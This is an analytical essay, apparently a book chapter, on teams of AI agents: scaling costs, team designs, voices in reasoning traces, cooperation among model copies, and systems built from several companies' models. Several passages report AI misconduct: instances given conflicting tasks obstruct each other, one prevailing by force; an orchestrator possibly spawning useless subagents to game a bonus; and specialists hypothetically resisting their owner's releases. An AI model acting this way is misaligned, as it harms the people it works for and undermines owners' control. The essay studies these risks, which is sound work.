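The most quoted figure for the benefit of teams comes from Anthropic's 2025 system. On an internal research test, a team of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. If this is a relative gain on a scale from 0 to 100, the single agent scored at most about 52.6, since a 90.2% gain on anything higher would exceed 100, and so it had a lot of room to improve.

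Anthropic also estimated that its agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses almost four times as many as one agent. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, differences in token use explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. Explained variance measures correlation, and the 90.2% figure comes from a different test, so this analysis doesn't show that tokens caused 80% of the gain. Still, Anthropic draws the natural conclusion that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the ...".

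This leaves open whether a single agent with four times the budget would have done as well. It might have filled its context window before it could spend the extra money. If so, teams are a way to apply more computation to a problem than fits in one context window, and the division into specialties is secondary.

The philosopher Toby Ord treats a swarm of agents as a new way to use computing on a finished model, and has estimated how effective it is. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarizes Ord's analysis in his newsletter, *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026). According to Clark, Ord found that four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four used half as many tokens as the single agent, so in theory the team could finish in half the time. More generally, using ten times as many agents helps as much as giving a single agent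 10^λ times as many tokens. Ord puts 10^λ at between 3 and 5, so λ is between about 0.5 and 0.7.

The tradeoff between time and money follows from this. Suppose one agent needs T tokens for a task, and a swarm of n agents performs like one agent with n^λ times the tokens that each member uses. Then each member needs T ÷ n^λ tokens, and the swarm needs T × n^(1−λ) in total. If all agents write at the same speed and never wait for one another, the results are:

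| Agents | Time, λ = 0.5 | Total tokens, λ = 0.5 | Time, λ = 0.7 | Total tokens, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 × T | 100% | 1 × T |
| 4 | 50% | 2 × T | 38% | 1.5 × T |
| 10 | 32% | 3.2 × T | 20% | 2 × T |
| 100 | 10% | 10 × T | 4% | 4 × T |

A hundred agents could thus finish in a tenth of the time at ten times the cost. Ord says people would use a swarm because they are in a hurry. λ may change for very large swarms, and it surely varies with the task.

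Part of the extra cost comes from coordination. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications such as a library catalog and an online shop. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose again. Wu and colleagues call eight the efficient size, but the owner pays for total tokens, which rose each time the team grew. Their measure of efficiency also leaves out the quality of the applications.

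One reason for the rise may be that the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the team. A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 8 agents have 28 pairs, 32 have 496, and 10,000 have almost 50 million. If all messages go through a coordinator, n specialists need only n links. Wu and colleagues built a similar system, with fixed roles and little direct contact between specialists. It matched other designs in quality and token use but took longer, presumably because agents had to wait for the coordinator.

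### One agent or several on the same budget

Researchers can tell whether organization itself helps only if they hold the amount of computing fixed. Kim, Gu and colleagues did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), testing 260 combinations of model, task and team design (180 in an earlier version). They used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks: web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software engineering and command-line work.

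They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the system pools their outputs. A centralized team has an orchestrator that assigns work and reviews it. In a decentralized team, the agents message one another directly. A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and direct messages between agents.

The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where agents can study revenue, costs and market trends separately, centralized teams did 80.8% better than a single agent. On web browsing, decentralized teams did 9.2% better. On the planning game, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Each move in the game depends on the moves before it, so there is little work to divide, and the agents use up part of a fixed budget updating one another.

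The single agent's ability mattered too. Once it solved more than about 45% of a set of tasks, adding agents tended to lower the score. A capable agent leaves fewer failures for a team to correct, but the overhead of coordination remains. The exact threshold is uncertain because the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in performance. The model is better at ranking designs, and identified the best one for 87% of the combinations that Kim and colleagues held back for testing.

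Mistakes also spread differently. Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for centralized teams, where the orchestrator could catch a mistake before it reached the final result. To see why checking helps so much, suppose ten agents each contribute one part of a report, and each part has a 5% chance of containing an error. Without checking, the chance of at least one error in the report is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If an orchestrator catches four out of five errors, the chance falls to 1% for each part and about 10% for the report. That is still about twice the chance of an error in a single unchecked part, so even a well-run team can be less reliable than its members.

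These results make the gain on financial analysis more impressive than Anthropic's 90.2%, since the teams had no more computing than the single agent. They also show that a fixed computing budget is a hard test for a team, because messages between agents leave less of the budget for reasoning. An owner with enough money can give every subagent a full budget of its own.

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, looked at that situation. They compared agents that could share notes in a common folder with the same number of agents working alone, and took the best result among the loners. The agents had no assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, a communicating team did about as well as four times as many separate agents, and its advantage grew with its size. Communication helped on two research problems as well, one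 about packing shapes tightly and one about shrinking a program that recognizes handwritten digits:

| Task | Agents and model | Best separate agent | Team | Previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 puzzles solved | 33, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6% | 8.0% | – |
| Packing score (higher is better) | 4, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.893 | 0.922 | 0.894 |
| Size of digit recognizer (smaller is better) | 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes | 2,461 bytes |

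Since nobody gave these agents specialties, the gains must come from sharing discoveries. Agents can build on each other's breakthroughs, and only one of them needs to explore each dead end. Some agents may have taken on different jobs, but the design did not require it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that working in teams helps, though it only weakly supports dividing the labor.

The two studies seem to conflict because they cover different conditions. Park and colleagues chose tasks that a single agent almost always fails or that have no upper limit. Progress on these tasks was easy to measure, and the agents had plenty of computing. They report that separate agents may do better when computing is scarce or there is no clear measure of progress. The losses in Kim and colleagues' study occurred when computing was limited and a single agent already did fairly well. Based on both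 results, a developer could use one agent for routine work and a team for hard problems with a reliable way to check the answer. The Navier–Stokes proof had all the features that favor a team.

### Folding subagents back into one agent

Many companies use teams of agents for routine work, and in October 2026 Anthropic advised them to reconsider. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) explains that businesses often give each department or type of problem its own subagent, until the system copies the organization chart. A typical design has a classifier that guesses what the customer wants, a fixed series of reasoning steps, separate branches for different groups of customers, and an orchestrator on top. Anthropic's engineers often hear afterwards that the model no longer needed most of this structure. One clear prompt, four or five simple tools for fetching data, and firm checks on the output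 would have covered most cases.

One company had about a dozen specialist subagents behind a single customer service agent, which slowed the answers and made it hard to keep a consistent tone. In comparisons at several companies, a single agent with "skills" frequently gave better results than either a team of subagents or one agent with a huge prompt, often with lower cost and less delay. A skill is a folder of specialist instructions and materials that the agent opens only when a task calls for it, so the system can specialize without a separate agent for each specialty.

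Anthropic recommends keeping subagents when one agent's performance measurably drops because its context is too full, when several jobs can run in parallel and their contexts can be discarded afterwards, or when an agent has trouble choosing among its tools or has conflicting instructions. Subagents are also useful for checking work and for limiting what each part of a system may access. Anthropic still uses them in many of its own products, including its research system.

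Better models may make teams unnecessary for some tasks, but not for all. Longer context windows and better judgment remove some reasons for using subagents, and the 45% threshold suggests that a task may stop benefiting from a team as models improve. But teams at the research frontier have grown from dozens of agents to thousands. The same owner may well cut its customer service team to one agent while assigning 10,000 to a mathematics problem.

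### A number that the owner chooses

In all of these systems, the owner or its software decides the number of agents. A lead agent can go from one agent to ten and back within minutes. OpenAI moved its agents between problems and replaced the model they ran on during the project. A company that follows Anthropic's advice can turn twelve specialists into one agent and twelve folders without the consent of any of them, whereas Smith's pin-maker would have had to dismiss or retrain a man to merge two operations. It makes more sense to treat the roles as a design choice within one system than to treat subagents as independent AIs, because then every such change would be a merger, a transfer or a death in a population, and the forecast for the future of power would have to change with it. The same holds for /swarm, even though the programmer who sets the task does not own the model.

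Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that today's agents cooperate efficiently when each treats the others as tools, sending a clear request and getting back a result. They struggle when they have to deal with long-lived peers that have their own goals and there is no clear hierarchy. Markets consist largely of such dealings, so success inside a scaffold is weak evidence of how well AIs with different owners would trade.

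If solving a problem takes 10,000 agents, the owner can't use fewer and still solve it. But the owner can replace any one of them with a fresh copy, so no single subagent gains leverage from the size of the team. Subagents can still come into conflict, even when they start from the same weights.

Large gains from teams would still support the first premise of the multipolar argument, that dividing work lets an AI system do more, at least for tasks that are easy to divide. Park and colleagues also found a task that a team solved reliably but no single agent could solve, which supports the patchwork hypothesis's warning about testing agents one at a time. That warning applies just as much when one company owns every agent.

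Gains from teams of agents could also affect the number of powers if they let developers buy speed. A developer with enough chips could then do in four days what would take a poorer rival months. Swarms could also speed up AI research. Ord had hoped to find a lower λ, which would have made them less useful for this. Clark reports that at the values Ord found, swarms could make an intelligence explosion more likely.

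## Whether the parts of one system have aims of their own

A system with one owner could still contain several parties if its parts pursued different ends. This is the strongest reply to the view that we learn nothing about the number of powers by counting parts, because it doesn't depend on who holds the weights.

The reply works only if the parts have aims of their own, not just different jobs for one client. An "aim" here means only a steady tendency to bring something about, so the question makes sense whether or not AI systems have experiences. An aim is a part's own if the part keeps pursuing it when the owner wants something else.

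### Voices in a chain of thought

The smallest parts that might have aims of their own are the voices that seem to argue inside a single model's reasoning. Evans and colleagues base part of their forecast of a plural intelligence explosion on an experiment about these voices, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* by Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026). They gave 8,262 problems, from logic puzzles to graduate-level science, to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four models without reasoning training. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct were the closest comparisons because each shares a base model with one of the reasoning models.

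Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read each trace, the text a model writes on the way to its answer. It looked for signs of dialogue, such as a question that the trace goes on to answer, a shift to another viewpoint, or a reconciliation of two views. Its counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's. These are the differences in how many traces showed each behavior, after adjusting for the problem and the length of the trace:

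| Behavior | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +34.5 points | +45.9 points |
| Shift of viewpoint | +21.3 points | +37.8 points |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 points | +34.4 points |

The judge model also divided each trace among imagined speakers. When DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", the judge found seven speakers, including one who proposed bold wordings and one who objected to any idea missing from the original. To test the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it 1,196 transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86), and it matched words to the right person 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. The judge can therefore tell real people apart, but it would presumably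 also find several speakers in a play by a single author.

The interventions are more informative. The researchers took a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature active on expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", mostly in conversation. They added this feature to the model's hidden state while it worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. One such puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model's reasoning traces became more like dialogues. Subtracting the feature lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

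Randomly chosen conversational features also helped more than randomly chosen features of other kinds, but only by about 4 points, so most of the gain seems to come from this one feature rather than from conversation in general. The researchers estimate that roughly a fifth of the gain came through habits such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. It is unclear how the rest came about.

In a further experiment, they trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on the same kind of puzzle with this reward:

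reward = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × correct format

Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% in 250 training steps. The reward did not favor dialogue, but question-and-answer exchanges and conflicts between viewpoints became more common. By step 120 the judge found two characters in the traces, one methodical and one experimental, and "we" had begun to appear in the text. Reconciliation hardly increased, which Kim and colleagues read as a sign that the approaches compete more than they combine.

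Imitating dialogues first also sped up learning. Qwen models that had done so reached about 38% by step 40, compared with 28% for models that had imitated monologues about the same problems. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 40% and 18% at step 150. A Qwen model that had imitated neither eventually caught up with the dialogue-trained one.

### One reward for all the voices

This is good evidence that a model can reason better by writing in several voices, but poor evidence that the voices have aims of their own, because the reward doesn't depend on which voice prevails. Suppose one voice proposes an expression that equals 31 and another proposes one that equals 32, which is the target. The trace earns the full reward of 1 if it ends with the correct expression, and only the 0.1 for format if it ends with the other. Training therefore favors patterns of argument that tend to end in the right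 answer, and a voice that defended its own proposal whether or not it was correct would lower the reward for the whole trace.

The voices can also act only through the model's single output, and they stop existing when the trace ends. Researchers could make them disagree more by changing one number. Kim and colleagues decline to say whether such a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. The distinction hardly matters for the distribution of power, since whoever runs the model gets one answer either way.

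It is also unclear whether the voices correspond to separate things inside the network. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, looked for eight roles, including a planner, an explorer and a verifier, in four open-weight models. To find the planner, for instance, they compared a model's internal activity when prompted to respond like a strategic planner with its activity when prompted not to plan. Comparisons like this gave one direction in the hidden state for each role.

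The eight directions overlapped so much that they amounted to between 1.9 and 3.7 independent ones, depending on the model. The most active direction only weakly matched the role visible in the text, and in two of the four models, guessing the most common roles worked better. The directions helped predict whether an answer would be correct, but not clearly more than random directions did. Herrmann and colleagues studied stages of problem-solving rather than personalities, so they have not refuted the society of thought. But they warn that their own term, "polylogue", doesn't imply discrete agents or voices.

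### How one agent comes to dominate a discussion

Agents that run separately are better candidates for having aims of their own, because each has its own context and gives its own answer. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) studied how such agents influence one another by having five of them discuss multiple-choice questions for five rounds, with each able to see the others' contributions. All five ran on the same model, and in some trials their prompts gave them roles such as doctor, mathematician or careless student.

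The discussions closely followed a model of opinion change that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Write sᵢ for agent i's initial belief and bᵢ(t) for its belief after t rounds. The next belief is

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢ sᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) [αᵢ bᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t)].

Here γᵢ is agent i's stubbornness, or its attachment to its initial belief. αᵢ is the weight it gives to its current belief relative to the others' beliefs, and wᵢⱼ is the share of its attention given to agent j.

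Suppose two agents give all their attention to each other, with α = 0. Agent A starts out certain that an answer is right and has a stubbornness of 0.8, while agent B starts out certain that it is wrong and has a stubbornness of 0.2. Their beliefs settle where

b_A = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × b_B and b_B = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × b_A,

which gives about 0.95 for A and 0.76 for B. The average is 0.86, so A has 86% of the influence on the outcome, although nothing in the example makes A more likely to be right. With equal stubbornness, each agent would have half.

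In general, the group's final belief is a weighted average of the initial beliefs. Bause and colleagues found that the weights change from question to question, which is why they call the team a mixture of experts. The team fits the original 1991 sense of the term, in which each expert gives a complete answer, except that the weights emerge from the discussion rather than from a separate router.

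Influence went mostly to stubborn agents and to confident ones, especially those that were confident relative to the next most confident agent. Competent agents also tended to have more influence, but confidence is an imperfect guide to competence. Bause and colleagues show that a team beats its best member when the gains from specialization and diversity exceed the loss from listening to the wrong agent. The agents usually reached a consensus, even when they started far apart.

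All five agents were trying to answer the same question, so their unequal influence does not imply a conflict of interest. An agent's role affected its influence, so the owner could shift influence by rewriting the prompts. But the result would matter if an agent acquired a different aim, because a confident agent that refuses to change its position could have far more than a fifth of the influence in a team of five.

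### Copies that act as one

If the parts of a system are copies of one mind, they might share its aims so fully that they act as a single party. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) gives the reasoning behind the superorganisms that Bostrom later described, which are groups of emulations (human brains run as software) ready to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims.

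Copying makes an emulation's willingness to be deleted very profitable. People are much more productive when they are rested and focused, so an employer could save an emulation at its best moment, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A member of a superorganism would accept deletion, while an emulation that wanted to survive would resist. If wages fell to the cost of running the hardware, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computers.

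Deletion also keeps the copies loyal, because the employer can test a saved emulation's motives at length before copying it, and a copy that runs only briefly has little time to change its values. Shulman adds an argument that applies even if the original is selfish. If an original, A, makes two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both, A does best if B and C care equally about each other, so A has reason to train them to do so.

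Shulman concludes that superorganisms would make a singleton easier to form. Billions of copies of one trusted mind could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force without their loyalties drifting. Two rival superorganisms could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams, with a copy from each side watching the other. His January 2010 talk in Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extended the argument to intelligent programs in general. Many of today's subagents already work as he described, starting from the same saved weights, doing one task and ending.

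The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values guarantee less than Shulman supposed, since even agents with exactly the same values can coordinate badly. Loyalty is strong in small groups and much weaker in large ones, both in nature and in human organizations, which suggests that it takes a lot of resources to maintain at scale. Property rights and contracts could secure many of the same gains with fewer resources, since an emulation could agree before being copied that the copy will end when it can no longer pay for its own upkeep.

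Hanson's most relevant objection is that copies working on different tasks adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. An owner who keeps replacing them with the saved original protects their loyalty but loses their experience. Suppose a copy becomes 1% more productive at its own task every day. After 100 days it produces 2.7 times as much as the original, and replacing it would forfeit that gain. The most valuable specialists would therefore also have had the most time for their loyalty to drift.

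The tradeoff may be less severe for AI agents, because an owner can save an agent's notes, delete the agent and give the notes to a fresh copy. But if the drift is in the notes, the fresh copy inherits it.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a world of emulations in which copies of the same human have common interests without being a single agent. These copies form a clan, whose members trust one another more than family members or identical twins do today. The clan borrows money, bargains over wages, accepts legal liability and takes part in politics as a unit. It also tries to keep its members from arguing or competing with one another.

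But copies diverge as soon as they begin to have different experiences, and clans don't take up the whole of their members' lives. In Hanson's earlier chapter, *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014), emulations base their identity largely on the team they work in. Firms and cities have to guard against clans that favor their own members, and Hanson thinks shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of both. The factions in this picture come from descent from different originals and have little to do with specialization. A firm with workers from five clans could therefore contain five factions, while a firm staffed entirely by one clan might contain none, however many professions its workers had.

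### What copies do when their payoffs differ

Researchers can partly test these ideas with language models by putting copies of a model in situations where their interests conflict. They usually use the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round. Eight defected essentially every time, while the older GPT-4o chose more or less at random. The researchers then told each model how similar the other player's decisions were to its own, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six models switched to full cooperation at a similarity between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini kept defecting even at 100%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at the highest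 levels.

In their written reasoning, the models that switched nearly always tried to maximize their own payoff rather than to be generous, and many treated the similarity score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the other player copies your choice with probability b and otherwise defects, cooperating earns you 3b points on average and defecting earns you 2, so cooperating is better when b is greater than two thirds.

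This kind of unity is fragile. Kundu and colleagues prove that under such reasoning, exact copies will settle on the best outcome that they can reach by all acting alike. But exact copies need the same base model, the same numerical precision, the same surrounding software and the same prompt, and subagents with different roles already fail the last condition. For inexact copies, the guaranteed result can fall short of that best outcome by up to

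(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) × the range of possible payoffs,

where n is the number of players. With a similarity of 95%, the possible shortfall is 5% of the range for two players, 37% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Larger groups won't necessarily do that badly, but similarity alone no longer guarantees much. In the experiments, too, cooperation became much harder with more than two players.

The history a model sees can also affect how it treats other agents. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how much of the earlier play a model could see in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. As the history length increased from 1 to 80, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 99% to about 25%, with large swings along the way. Three other models cooperated about 100% of the time at every length. So for some models, the same weights can produce an agent that cooperates or one that mostly defects, depending on what is in its context.

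How much a model cooperates also depends a lot on who trained it. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the developer explained more of the variation than size or reasoning ability did. An owner can apparently make a system's parts somewhat more cooperative by choosing the right model.

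Cooperation among copies is still hard to interpret. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used a game in which players contribute to a common fund to avert a shared disaster. Several models correctly identified the better choice at each level of risk but contributed the same amount regardless. None of the models stopped contributing even when scripted partners made every contribution a waste. Copies that share a fixed habit of contributing will look like a loyal team, but the habit shows little about what they would do if their interests clashed.

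### Confusion, contradictory orders and separate interests

A group of agents can fail as a team even when no member has a separate aim. Anthropic gave four agents a decision to make, such as whom to hire, and divided the necessary facts among them so that the facts they all had pointed to the wrong choice. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The agents in each group had the same goal, but they failed to share what they knew or to take in what the others told them.

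Copies can also interfere with each other because they are so alike. When 30 agents began work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their piece of the project the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, copies settled on one strategy and all defected at once, which lowered everyone's score. Such agents may do badly as a group, but it would be odd to blame this on too much independence.

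Anthropic came closest to showing a clash of aims when it gave three instances of one model incompatible tasks. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Each soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and obstructed them in return. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended with one instance prevailing by force or with no settlement. Shared weights did not prevent the conflict, so copying alone can't justify Bostrom's and Shulman's assumption of loyalty.

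But the conflicting aims came from the instructions. A person who gave three human contractors the same contradictory orders would also get a fight, and could end it by withdrawing two of the orders. In several runs, the instances themselves agreed to compare the three versions' performance, and the losers gave way, abandoning what they had been told to do. The table compares these cases with the one that would support the multipolar reply:

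| Situation | Goals of the agents | What would end the trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Facts scattered among four agents | The same | Putting all the facts in front of one agent |
| Thirty agents choosing the same name | The same | A rule for dividing up the work |
| Three agents with incompatible tasks | Opposed, because of their instructions | Consistent instructions |
| Agents with aims of their own | Opposed, whatever their instructions | Retraining, replacing or bargaining with them |

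None of these experiments produced a clear example of the last row. They mostly lasted hours or less, and the researchers assigned the goals, so they were unlikely to reveal aims that develop slowly.

In intermediate cases, an agent follows its instructions in a way that its owner would reject. In Anthropic's example, an agent told to buy new shoes should understand that its user also cares about size and price, but it may pursue the purchase and ignore both. An agent can also satisfy the measure of success instead of the purpose behind it, as Moonshot AI's orchestrator might have done by starting useless subagents to collect a bonus. A single misreading is an error, but if the same agent pursues the same measure in every job, even after its owner objects, the behavior begins to look like an aim.

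Specialization is most likely to create such aims during training. Subagents that differ only in their prompts lose their roles when the prompts change. Separately trained specialists could differ more deeply, because each may have been rewarded for different behavior. For example, a specialist trained to report as many software flaws as possible might conflict with one trained to get programs finished quickly, whatever their instructions, and might keep delaying releases that the owner wanted. A developer can reduce this risk by rewarding specialists for the success of the whole job, as the voices in a reasoning model share one reward, but it is then harder to tell how much each specialist contributed.

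Even if a specialist had an aim of its own, it could cause trouble but would not be an independent power while its owner could retrain or replace it. If agents acted together against their owner's wishes, the group as a whole might count as a new pole of power, but the individual agents would not.

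## Systems built from parts that belong to different owners

A part with no unusual aims can still be independent if another company owns it. Many AI products now combine models from several companies, and researchers have found ways to join experts that different organizations trained. These systems fall between the pin shop and the coat, because one party runs the whole system while others supply the parts.

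### One database, four mixes of models

Cursor sells a coding tool that offers other developers' models alongside its own. In July 2026 it compared several mixes of models on one large job (Lin, 2026, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*). Cursor had swarms of agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust, using only the 835-page manual. It graded the results on database tests that the agents did not know about, and its staff then read the code to check for cheating.

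Planner agents split the job into pieces, and worker agents wrote the code. A planner never wrote code and a worker never planned, so neither filled its context with the other's business. Cursor tried four mixes, and The Decoder lists what each run cost:

| Planner | Workers | Owners of the models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | Anthropic and Cursor | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | xAI, part of SpaceX | $1,928 |
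| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | Anthropic and Cursor | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | $10,565 |

After four hours the swarms passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, and all four later reached 100%. Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run and usually more than 90%, so the price of the worker model accounted for most of the difference in cost. The GPT-5.5 workers cost $9,373, while the Composer workers under Opus cost $411. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but planning with it cost slightly less because it wrote far less. The workers under Fable 5 used several times as many tokens as those under Opus, so the whole run cost more.

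Cursor also ran the same mixes on an older version of its swarm software, and after four hours those runs had passed between 11% and 77% of the tests. With Grok 4.5, the old software produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, in which agents make incompatible changes to the same code, and Cursor stopped the run within two hours. The new software had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. On this task, Cursor's scaffold seems to have mattered more than whose models it ran.

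Cursor has an interest in these results because it sells the product and owns Composer, so it gains if customers believe that cheap workers are good enough. Fortune (2026) also reported that SpaceX, which owns Grok, had agreed in June to buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in stock. Cursor describes a single run of each mix on each version of the software, and it did not try every pairing of planner and worker. SQLite's code is public, so much of it was probably in every model's training data. The models might look less interchangeable on an unfamiliar program.

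With those reservations, the costs give a rough measure of a supplier's power. If Anthropic had refused to supply either of its models, the cheapest remaining mix would have cost $589 (44%) more, so Anthropic could have raised its bill by about that much before Cursor did better to switch. If xAI had refused as well, Cursor would have had to use GPT-5.5 at nearly eight times the cost of the original mix, unless an untested mix was cheaper. Anthropic's leverage in this job depended on the gap to the next best substitute and had little to do with how much of the work Opus did.

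### A supplier that tried to leave

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026, and two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it was not confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service because, in its experience, Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts. Its agreement with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI proposed to keep the existing models running until November 12, 76 days after the notice, but to supply no new ones during that time. Anthropic had similarly cut off Windsurf, another coding tool, in June 2025 after news that OpenAI was going to buy it.

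Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of the tool's AI traffic, according to Gear Live (2026). The rest ran on models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and Cursor itself. Brandsit's *OpenAI cuts Cursor off from its models following its acquisition by SpaceX* adds that Anthropic gave Claude more computing power in Cursor, and that users could still reach OpenAI's models through their own accounts. Truell had good reason to play down the loss, and that 5% may include some of the hardest work, but Cursor was clearly going to keep working.

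OpenAI never cut off access. It extended the deadline, and *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it announced a new agreement on December 2. The tool, now called Grok Build, offers the whole GPT-6 family, and OpenAI gets stronger protections over how its models and their outputs may be used. It is hard to tell from the announcement which side gave up more.

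A company that rents out a model keeps some control over it because the weights stay on computers of the company's choosing. It can end the service, hold back new versions or attach conditions. But withdrawing a model can weaken that control. Analysts at IDC (2026) wrote in September that OpenAI's withdrawal gave SpaceX a stronger reason to turn Grok into a direct competitor. They also suggested that Anthropic may have kept supplying Claude because it valued access to SpaceX's computing power. If so, each company had something the other wanted, which resembles the trade behind Smith's coat more than anything between an orchestrator and its subagents does.

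### What a supplier gives up with the weights

The Composer workers in the SQLite experiment also had an outside supplier, Moonshot AI, which took no part in the run. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot had published. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed this in March after users noticed references to Kimi. Cursor said that about a quarter of the computing used to make the finished model went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's further training.

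Composer 2.5 has the same base, according to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The license requires anyone with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit Moonshot AI.

Three developers therefore contributed to the cheapest SQLite run, but Moonshot AI could not have stopped it. Once a customer has downloaded the weights, the maker cannot switch them off, see what they are doing or raise the price. It can still sue over the license or decline to publish its next model, though the second matters more to a customer that relies on regular improvements. Cursor may not rely on Moonshot's improvements for long. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX to Acquire AI Startup Cursor for $60B* cites a post that describes Cursor's next model, Composer 3, as trained from scratch without Kimi.

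An operator can also combine models from several makers and keep sole control of the system. Jain, Raju and colleagues (2024) built the system in *Composition of Experts* from five downloaded models made by Alibaba, Google and Meta. The researchers all worked for SambaNova, which makes the chips the system ran on. They first considered training a router to choose the best model for each prompt, but found that very similar prompts had different best models, with no pattern a router could learn. They suggest this may be because the models' training data overlapped. Their router instead sorts prompts into categories such as medicine or coding, and sends each category to the model that does best on it overall.

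The noisy labels show that separate ownership does not guarantee a division of labor. Different companies had made these models, but on a single prompt the models had no clear specialties for a router to use.

### Experts that data owners can take back

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), comes closest to an MoE layer with several owners. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed it for organizations such as hospitals and financial firms that have valuable text but cannot share it. The merging works like this:

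1. Ai2 trains a model with 7 billion parameters on public text, and every data owner gets a copy.
2. Each owner duplicates the copy's feed-forward networks. The duplicate becomes the owner's expert and trains on the private text. The original networks stay frozen and run beside it as a second expert, and the attention layers stay frozen too.
3. The owner also trains a row of numbers, rᵢ, that tells a router when to choose the new expert. The row starts out as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents.
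4. The owner hands over the expert and the row, and keeps the text.
5. Whoever assembles the model puts the experts side by side and stacks the rows to form the router's matrix. The merged model works without further training, though a short tuning of the router on public text improves it a little.

For a token with hidden state h, expert i then gets the score

sᵢ = rᵢ · h + bᵢ.

The term bᵢ is a negative correction for every expert except the public one. It keeps the router from sending tokens too readily to an owner's expert, which was trained to compete for them only with the public expert and not with other owners' experts.

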